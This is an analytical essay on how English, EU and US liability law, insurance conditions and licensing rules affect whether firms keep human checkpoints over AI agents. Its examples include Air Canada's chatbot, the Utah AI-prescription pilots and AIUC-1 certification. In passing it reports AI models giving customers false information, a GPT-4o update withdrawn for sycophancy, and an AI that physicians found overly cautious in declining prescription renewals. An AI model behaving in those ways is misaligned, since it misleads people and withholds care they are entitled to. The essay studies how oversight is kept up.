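In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. This legal statement sets out how existing English law applies to harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. It does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

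The taskforce concluded that English law needs no new liability regime for AI. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's view that courts are likely to find professionals negligent if they do not oversee an AI system's outputs. Professionals should also investigate a system before using it for clients, test that it suits the task and be able to explain broadly how it works.

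The taskforce also thinks that a professional can be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable colleague would have used it. Its examples include a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider AI-assisted review of a large volume of documents, and a radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumors. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) acknowledges that this view may be hard to reconcile with the need for human oversight when the system is more accurate than the clinician.

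The two duties are compatible, but together they do little to keep professionals delegating only part of their work. The duty to oversee outputs does not require a professional to choose the subgoals. An accountant may satisfy it by examining only the finished books, if she examines them well enough. And once most of her colleagues use agents, she may have to justify doing the work by hand.

Professional custom could still keep reviews going for longer than the Hand formula would. The standard of care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so an accountant who doesn't check the bank reconciliation when her colleagues all do risks liability, even if the agent rarely errs. However, English law doesn't require her to follow the majority. Under the *Bolam* test, as refined in *Bolitho*, she has a defense if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she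 did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A respectable minority of firms could therefore begin to drop checkpoints and, if they had few errors, give everyone else a defense for doing the same.

A patient harmed by an AI tool's mistake can also go uncompensated when everyone has behaved reasonably. Clyde & Co point out that if a clinician was right to rely on a tool but its output was wrong, there is no breach of duty and the claim against the clinician fails. The patient may then have to pursue the developer, but British product liability law does not fit pure software well. As AI becomes more reliable, it will be reasonable to rely on it more often, so a growing share of the remaining mistakes could leave patients in this position.

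### Whether the customer should have checked

Companies have tried to avoid liability by arguing that the person who read an AI system's output could have checked it. Air Canada did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told a man booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that excluded applications made after travel.

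Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

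The regional court in Munich took a similar view on 28 May 2026, when it granted a preliminary injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI-generated search summaries had falsely linked a publisher to subscription scams. German courts normally treat search engines as intermediaries, which have to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. But the judges held that the summaries were Google's own statements, partly because they contained claims found on none of the linked pages. They reasoned that Google alone controls the AI and its algorithms, and they rejected Google's argument that users could check the links themselves.

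Neither decision requires a company to put a person between the AI and the customer. The Munich judges thought Google could check its summaries against the source pages, using control mechanisms if necessary. They were also willing to consider a duty to check that began only after a complaint, but this did not help Google because it had not checked even after the publisher complained. A company could meet such a duty with automated tests and a good complaints department, while the AI answers millions of questions unsupervised.

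German law is also unsettled. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as agreeing with the Munich ruling, and the Hamm case may go to the Federal Court of Justice. But *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) describes a contrary Berlin ruling of 1 June, in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. The judges held that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

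### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the clearest move toward strict liability. It revises the rules on defective products, explicitly includes software, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The directive makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then rebut that presumption. A manufacturer that still controls a product's software after the sale can also be liable for defects introduced by later updates.

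Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. A patient harmed by a diagnostic agent could therefore have a claim, but the company with the wrong monthly accounts could not.

Liability also depends on a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts will have to decide whether an agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 is defective if a careful accountant or doctor errs more often. If they decide that it is not, victims will bear some of the remaining harm even under this form of strict liability.

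The directive gives manufacturers some reason to care how often people must check an agent's work. Courts consider both a product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective. A developer that tells users to review every result, knowing that most won't, may struggle to rely on that instruction in its defence. It could instead build in a checkpoint that users can't skip, or make the agent safe enough to run without one. As agents improve, making them safe enough to run without a checkpoint will often be cheaper, and the product will be easier to sell.

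### The reviewer as a crumple zone

A person who supervises an AI system may be blamed for failures that she could do little to prevent. Botero Arcila (2023) asks in *AI Liability in Europe* who should compensate a job applicant for discrimination by an AI tool: the developer, the company that bought it, or the personnel officer who was "supervising" its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

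The standard example is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber test vehicle failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her while the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years' probation.

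Htin treats the driver as a "liability sponge", because people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system predictably lose attention. This is a fair criticism of Uber's design, but the driver could still have watched the road and braked. The case is better evidence that companies assign people tasks they tend to perform badly than that those people have no control. A clinician who has to verify a scan pattern that no human eye can see is closer to having no control.

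The danger for delegation grain is that firms will keep a reviewer because she is convenient to blame. Negligence law in principle gives them little credit for this, since a review that catches nothing prevents no harm, but in practice a signed log can make a firm look careful. An employer generally still has to pay for an employee's negligence, so a salaried reviewer protects it more from criminal charges and bad publicity than from damages. An outside professional who signs the work and carries her own liability insurance would protect it better. In both cases, the reviewer's involvement is likely to be nominal.

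Htin proposes three duties in response:

- Companies that deploy AI would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. A judge might have to record her own reasoning before seeing a risk score, and hospital staff would practice on cases in which the AI fails.
- Developers would have to show that they followed a recognized technical standard. If their system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence until they did so.
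- Both would have to monitor systems after release, report failures and fix known faults.

The proposal to redesign the reviewer's job is the most relevant to an intermediate grain, because it would make checkpoints work better. But good reviews cost more. Suppose a well-designed review costs $60 instead of $30 and catches 95% of mistakes instead of 80%. Under the Hand formula, firms could drop it once the error rate fell below 1.26%, compared with 0.75% for the cheaper review. To keep people involved, a duty to provide workable oversight would therefore have to apply whatever the error rate. It would then act as a fixed rule, more like regulation or the duties attached to a license than ordinary negligence.

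Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person is not reduced when a third party, such as a careless reviewer, also contributed to the harm.

### When liability moves away from the user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and makes the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the user-in-charge, generally immune from prosecution for the way a vehicle drives while it is driving itself. The Act covers vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. A company known as the authorized self-driving entity answers to regulators instead. Crash victims can claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The user-in-charge must still take over when the vehicle signals her to, and she loses her immunity if she does not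 do so in time.

A driver whose car only helps with steering and speed remains responsible for how it drives. Users therefore have a legal reason to prefer a full handover to a partial one.

The strength of that reason depends on prices. Suppose a similar rule applied to bookkeeping agents, with the user paying for mistakes if she reviewed the work and the developer paying if she handed over everything. With the $30 review and a 1% error rate, reviewing would cost her $40 per job and handing over would cost her nothing. She would hand over the work even if the agent were wrong half the time. The developer, however, would face $50 of expected damages per job. If it added the $50 to the price of unsupervised use, she would go back to reviewing. At a 0.5% error rate, the surcharge would be only $25, against $35 for reviewing, so she would hand over the work despite the surcharge. The rule therefore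 encourages users to hand over work too early only if developers do not charge more for unsupervised use, for instance because they charge one flat rate for all use.

The Act also requires the government to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it makes the user's immunity depend on prior authorization. Office agents lack this safeguard, so a company can let an accounting agent close its books without anyone having to authorize the agent first.

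The taskforce's statement supports the same view for AI in general, but less firmly. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that a "developer and/or deployer" is highly likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The deployer may well be the company that handed the work to the AI, so handing it over would not necessarily free the company from liability. Courts would also consider how much supervision the company *should* have exercised, so it could not avoid liability simply by removing its checkpoints.

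A company that keeps checkpoints runs a small additional risk that, if it sues the developer for its own losses, a court will reduce its damages because it didn't intervene when errors first appeared. A company that looks at 16 results a month has more chances to fail to intervene than one that looks only at the finished books.

Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the taskforce's view that they are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The taskforce also accepts that, unless the law develops, courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable when systems are more autonomous. If so, the company that deploys an agent would be the main target for claims and would have more reason to supervise the agent.

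People have long delegated whole projects to human agents under agency law. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this law to AI and finds familiar problems: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, has discretion, and may not act loyally. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. But agency law gives no general reason to delegate tasks of intermediate size rather than whole projects. A principal may give an agent wide discretion, and is generally bound by what the agent does within its authority.

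### What weakens the incentive

Contracts can move losses to whoever has the least bargaining power. A&O Shearman describe application developers as a "squeezed middle" because their customers may refuse to accept liability that the developers cannot pass on to model developers either. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that argument failed because it never produced them, so the case gives little guidance on whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. Under the EU directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

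Some disclaimers discourage human review. The taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to be responsible for a chatbot's output as its own statement if the provider clearly labels the output as AI-generated and states that nobody reviews it. Defamation law encourages review, because, as Whittaker notes, several common defenses are unavailable for wholly AI-generated statements that no person has reviewed.

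Claimants may also be unable to prove what an agent would have done with better instructions or closer supervision. English courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, and experts can rerun a system with different inputs. But litigation is expensive, and few people will bring a claim over a few hundred dollars, as the Air Canada passenger did. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, a $30 review at the 1% error rate saves the firm $4 rather than $40, so the firm will not carry it out.

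A firm also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an agent makes a $5 million mistake once in 10,000 jobs, and a $30 review would catch 80% of such mistakes. The review prevents an expected $400 of harm per job. But a firm with $250,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the review saves it an expected $20, and it has a financial reason to skip it. Even if mistakes became more damaging as they became rarer, liability could not keep people involved once the damage exceeded the firm's assets, unless someone else, such as an insurer, covered the rest.

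## Insurance policies and underwriting conditions

Suppose the firm with $250,000 in assets buys insurance against the $5 million mistake. The mistake costs an average of $500 per job, or $100 with the $30 review. Leaving aside overheads and profit, an insurer that can tell whether the firm reviews its work would charge $100 per job with review and $500 without, so reviewing saves the firm a net $370 per job. An insurer that can't tell has to charge every firm the same. A firm that pays $30 for a review then saves nothing on its premium and has a reason to stop reviewing, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

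The firm also needs a reason to buy the policy. Without insurance it can lose only its own assets, so its average loss is $25 per job and it would not willingly pay even $100 for cover. But many firms can't do business without insurance, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that this lets insurers control access to a market.

### How an insurer could fix the grain

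Insurers can influence their customers through exclusions, conditions, premiums and audits. The clauses in this table are invented.

| Tool | Example for an accounting firm that uses agents | Could it fix the delegation grain? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The policy does not pay for losses caused by AI | Only if it is limited to work that nobody reviewed |
| Condition of cover | The policy pays only if an accountant approved each reconciliation | Yes, for as long as the insurer keeps the condition |
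| Premium | The firm gets 25% off if it has a checkpoint after every subgoal | No, because the firm can decline the discount |
| Audit | An outside auditor inspects the approval logs every year | Not alone, but it helps the insurer enforce the other three |

A condition of cover binds the firm that buys the policy much as a rule would, but the insurer chooses the condition for commercial reasons. If the agent errs a hundred times less often, the average loss falls to $5 per job without review and $1 with it. A firm whose insurer insists on review then pays $31 per job for review and cover, while a competing insurer that drops the condition can offer cover for $5. The condition will probably not last unless every insurer keeps it. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could make them all keep it, and Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require minimum controls.

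### What policies now say about AI

Most policies do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. These include policies for cyber incidents, general liability, company directors and technology firms. An accounting firm with silent cover may pay the same premium whether it checks 16 results a month or none, so its insurance weakens the incentive liability gives it to check them.

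The 90% figure is probably right in direction, since most standard policies are older than AI agents, but it can only be a rough estimate. Trout and colleagues quote the view that insurers do not know their exposure because they have not asked for the data. Trout and two co-authors also work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents and raised $15 million when it launched (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated and point to this commercial interest.

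Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
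- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

These exclusions do not favor firms that give AI medium-sized tasks over those that give it whole jobs or small steps. The Insurance Services Office defines generative AI as a model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which covers both an agent that closes the books by itself and a chatbot whose draft an accountant rewrites line by line. A firm with such an exclusion bears its own AI losses however closely it supervises the work. It may review more carefully because its own money is at stake, but the insurer does not reward it for doing so.

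The standard exclusions also matter less to accountants than to manufacturers or shops, because a client who relied on wrong accounts would normally claim on the accountant's professional liability policy, not on general liability. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers moved during 2025 from silence on AI to either "explicit affirmative warranties or absolute exclusions". A warranty is traditionally a promise by the policyholder that must hold for the policy to pay. A firm that only had to promise to test its agents and keep logs could delegate whole projects, but if it had to promise that an accountant examines every AI result, its cover would depend on the size of the tasks it delegated.

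### What insurers accept in place of a person

Underwriters, who decide whom to insure and on what terms, ask about human involvement. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent recommends actions or executes them, how much oversight it gets, and how often reviewers override it. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, calls the degree of autonomy a "first-order rating variable" because it affects how often claims arise and how large they are. Override rates might help to identify reviewers who approve an agent's work without reading it. But careful reviewers will also override less as agents improve, so a low rate alone can't show that reviewers aren't reading.

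The answers can affect the premium. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying the expected loss by factors for the system's design, the sector and the risk of many simultaneous claims, then adding a profit margin. Checkpoints would lower the design factor. In cyber insurance, discounts for good security reach 25%. An accounting firm that reviews 16 subgoals a month for each of ten clients, at $20 a review, spends $38,400 a year. A 25% discount would cover that cost only if the firm's annual premium were at least $153,600. As agents make fewer mistakes, the premium should fall, and the same percentage discount will save the firm less money.

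AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, shows in more detail what might satisfy an insurer. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the international Financial Stability Board, includes the requirements and controls from the July 2026 release. The standard separates controls that a company "should" have from those it "may" have. When an agent acts through other software, for example to issue a refund, the company "should" restrict it to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it does, but the standard lists human approval of sensitive operations only as a control the company "may" have.

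Two other requirements that involve human oversight are optional: flagging risky outputs for human review, and letting users pause or redirect the system. A company that opts into the flagging requirement should define risky outputs and detect them automatically, but assigning people to review them is still optional.

The standard does call for human decisions about the agent itself. A designated person should approve it before release, and an accountable lead should approve later changes, such as a switch to a different model. At least every three months, outside testers should check whether the agent invents facts, exceeds its scope or misuses its tools. An agent that met all these requirements could still close a client's books from start to finish without a person choosing the subgoals. Certification does not require checkpoints, though an insurer could add that condition.

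This seems deliberate. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that controls on consequential actions "may include" prior human approval, value limits, automated monitoring and escalation to a person, depending on the situation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues in introducing the standard that ordinary human-in-the-loop governance "simply doesn't apply in the same way" when an agent completes a complex workflow alone. The actuary Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, attributes the difficulty of pricing agents to thin audit trails and unpredictable behavior. Detailed logs and repeated tests address both problems more directly than a reviewer's approval does.

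The first policy based on the standard fits this pattern. In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs (2026) announced cover for voice agents that handle customer support, sales and scheduling. Businesses have deployed more than three million agents on its platform. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification involves over 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and ElevenLabs says the test results persuaded insurers to offer the policy. A supervisor can hardly approve every sentence of a live phone call, so the insurers appear to have accepted testing in place of step-by-step approval. However, the announcement is marketing, and the value of any policy depends on its exclusions.

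Other insurers sell standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, covering failures such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues consider these limits 10 to 100 times too low for the largest deployments. They think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

### Whether missing cover keeps people involved

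If insurers refuse to cover autonomous agents, firms might keep people in charge rather than bear the risk themselves. A lack of insurance has held back industries before. Trout and colleagues recount that American electric utilities would not invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and that major construction projects stalled when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed AI adoption for fear of errors.

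A firm that adopts AI slowly does not necessarily have people choose the subgoals and agents carry them out, and fear of errors is a different obstacle from a lack of insurance. Refusals to insure would keep people choosing the subgoals only if insurers covered supervised agents but not unsupervised ones. Current exclusions apply to both, and policies that do not mention AI ("silent cover") may cover both.

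Certification could instead make autonomous work insurable and remove one reason for keeping a person at each checkpoint. A finance director worried about an uninsured loss can buy a certified agent and a policy, and may then find it hard to justify 16 reviews a month as well. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

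The AIUC-1 text and the ElevenLabs policy support this view, though one standard and one announcement are a small sample. Missing cover can slow the move to coarser delegation while insurers have little data. The delay is probably temporary, because insurers make money by finding risks they can cover, and more reliable agents are easier to cover.

### What cyber insurance changed

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and ransomware, is the closest precedent for a market in which insurers set conditions on fast-changing technology. Insurers were slow to insist on minimum security controls, though they eventually agreed on some, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think earlier requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021. They blame competition between insurers for weakening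 underwriters' ability to demand better security.

There is some evidence that the conditions worked. In a survey of German businesses, losses among insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. During the ransomware surge, the gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best and worst 25% of American insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020.

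Trout and colleagues believe that careful selection of customers, required controls and security advice all contributed, and that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap. This is plausible, but selection could explain much of the gap. An insurer that accepts only well-protected customers will have fewer claims even if none of them changes its behavior, and the German firms that bought insurance may have been more careful from the start. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurers improve security. Insurance can also encourage crime, since an insured victim may be better able to pay a ransom.

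The conditions also had limited reach. Insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses, and insured firms recover just 28% of their losses in an average breach. A firm that expects to bear most of its losses has less reason to accept an expensive condition.

Cyber insurers also mostly asked for controls that were cheap to verify. Over the past decade they replaced many manual assessments with automated scans, which take minutes and make small policies profitable. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues expect model developers and cloud companies to supply similar data, including records of whether human checkpoints work as designed. Such a record could show that the agent stopped and an accountant clicked "approve", but not that she examined the reconciliation. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers will probably prefer transaction caps, restricted permissions and logs to conditions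 about human judgment.

Malpractice insurance for anesthesiologists suggests that insurers can influence professional judgment when they have good evidence. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled claims data, identified safer practices and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted them. The death rate among patients fell tenfold over about two decades, to roughly 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, though insurance was only one of the causes. Insurers could reward well-run checkpoints in the same way if claims data showed that the checkpoints prevented losses, but such data are still scarce for AI agents.

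### When one flaw reaches every policyholder

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims a year. If the claims are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 90 and 110, and a fund of $130 million will almost always cover them.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes a $1 million loss at every firm. The average annual cost is still $100 million, but in a year when that happens the insurer owes $10 billion, about 77 times the size of the fund.

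A milder version of this is possible because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the update about a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A similar change that made a model too willing to accept doubtful invoices could affect thousands of firms before anyone noticed. The risk is lower because developers have several models and many applications can switch to another company's model in an emergency.

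Insurers now reduce this risk with low policy limits and exclusions for failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, even though they would remove cover for some invented facts and other errors that customers worry about. The exclusions are also hard to apply, because an insurer may need detailed logs to tell whether the model or the firm's own settings caused a loss.

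Correlated losses are the best reason for an insurer to value human checkpoints. Accountants at 10,000 firms are unlikely to all overlook the same flaw at once, while an AI checker built on the faulty model might miss it at every firm. If accountants at 90% of the firms caught the flaw in time, the insurer's bill would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. This reason could hold even if everyday mistakes fell a hundredfold, because a single bad update could still reach every customer.

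An insurer may still find cheaper protection than human checkpoints. It could require a checker from a different developer, cap the value of transactions or ask firms to delay updates. Trout and colleagues want the industry to develop automatic safeguards, such as circuit breakers that halt groups of agents when their behavior becomes abnormal. These would be an alternative to human checkpoints, though they could share weaknesses. AIUC warns that reliance on a few certifiers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". An insurer that takes this warning seriously has some reason to keep people checking alongside the software, but no particular reason to have them choose the subgoals.

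Insurers have the least influence over large firms. A multinational that can absorb a $50 million loss gains little from a policy with a $50 million limit. It can keep its own reserves or insure itself through a subsidiary, called a captive, and avoid an outside underwriter's conditions. Because it still bears its own losses, it has a financial reason to review its agents' work, but that reason weakens as the agents improve. It can also require a small accounting firm to carry AI insurance before hiring it, which would subject that firm to an underwriter's conditions.

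## Licensing and regulatory rules that require a person

A multinational that insures itself can avoid an underwriter's conditions, but it still needs an independent auditor to sign an opinion on its annual accounts. Rules that reserve an act for a person, or require a person to oversee a machine, are the clearest rule-like forces, and on paper they pass the hundredfold test. Their effect on delegation grain depends on which act a person must perform, how often, and whether a signature is enough.

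### What a license reserves

Licensing laws bar anyone without a license from performing certain acts, but they usually let assistants and software do the work leading up to those acts. The table shows typical American rules.

| Reserved act | How often a person must act | What she must do besides sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing a medicine | Once per prescription | Judge that the medicine suits the patient |
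| Filing a court document for a client | Once per document | Make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law |
| Issuing an audit opinion | Once a year | Take responsibility for planning and supervising the audit |
| Sealing engineering plans | Once per set of plans | Direct the design work as it proceeds |

All four rules call for judgment, but a lawyer can exercise hers after an agent has done all the research and drafting. An audit partner has to be involved earlier, though she can delegate much of the planning and supervision to her team.

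The engineering rule comes closest to requiring people to plan work at an intermediate level of detail. An engineer may seal only work over which she had "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean active engagement from conception to completion, and holds that reviewing finished documents is not enough. An engineer who let an agent design a whole bridge would fail that standard even if she then checked every calculation. Enforcement is weak, however, because state boards mostly act on complaints and a finished drawing shows little about who made the design decisions.

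None of these rules applies to a company's own monthly close. An American company needs no license to keep its own books, so it can have AI agents do all twelve closes from start to finish and have the auditor examine the results at the end of the year. Auditors of large listed companies also test internal controls, and they may ask for evidence that somebody reviewed the reconciliations. But an automated check can also count as a control, and auditors can usually test it fewer times than a manual one.

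### Two states that tightened their rules

Illinois has restricted AI in psychotherapy since August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may do administrative work such as scheduling, and it may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

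The Illinois law requires a person to conduct every exchange in a conversation, but for planning it requires a person only to approve a finished draft. This is almost the reverse of an arrangement in which people plan the work and AI agents carry it out.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or modify care on that ground, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Lawyers generally read the law as letting insurers approve requests automatically, so a person is required only for each decision to deny, delay or modify care.

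A doctor who is required to review a claim may still give it little attention. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the insurer had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours. SB 1120 gives regulators better grounds to object to such a process, but it sets no minimum time for a review.

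### Utah's waiver for prescriptions

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), but Utah's Office of AI Policy can waive state rules for one company for a limited time. Since January 2026, it has done so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines at $4 each. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

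Physician review decreases over three phases. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterward. (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers, but counts patients and doesn't divide them by type of medicine.) In the third phase, clinicians review only a random sample.

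Ordinarily, a licensed professional has to authorize every renewal, even if mistakes are extremely rare. Under the pilot, a good enough record removes that requirement, so the rule only delays the automation of renewals.

The early results are fairly good, though they come from the company's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic prefers to quote 97%, which counts a case as agreement if either the first physician or a second one approved the renewal, so it could not have been lower than 91%. The state has begun an independent review.

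Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined a renewal, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. So the reviewers are helping to make their own reviews unnecessary, much as the "codifier's curse" in Catalini and colleagues' model would predict.

Progress has been slower than the publicity suggests. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites.

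Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the program's immediate suspension. State officials refused, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. They have since set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah then went further with three new pilots, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). One lets Nolla Health's AI issue *first* prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance. For the next 500, the physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and after that checks a sample every week. The pilot runs until October 5, 2027.

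Doctronic's pilot arguably keeps people planning at a middle level of detail, even in its final phase. A physician chooses the medicine and has to see the patient at regular intervals, and the AI renews the prescription between visits. Nolla's system also chooses the treatment, but only from preapproved options and never for severe acne. Utah allowed this less than a year after it let AI carry out a physician's choice.

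### What European and British regulation requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known rule on human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Bookkeeping is not listed as a high-risk use, so the article would not normally cover an agent that closes a company's accounts.

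Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under a separate article, organizations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

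Article 14 does not require a person to approve each step or choose the subgoals. A bank could let an agent assess 1,000 loan applications overnight while a trained employee monitors the results and can halt the run. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a more autonomous agent may need stronger controls, but these could be better alarms rather than more checkpoints. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

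These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Firms will therefore design many of their agent workflows before Article 14 applies.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

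Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, is one of the few rules aimed directly at nominal human involvement. European regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token approval doesn't count. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The lender therefore can't necessarily escape the rule by having an employee sign the refusal. However, the article protects the person affected by a decision and has no bearing on who plans the work.

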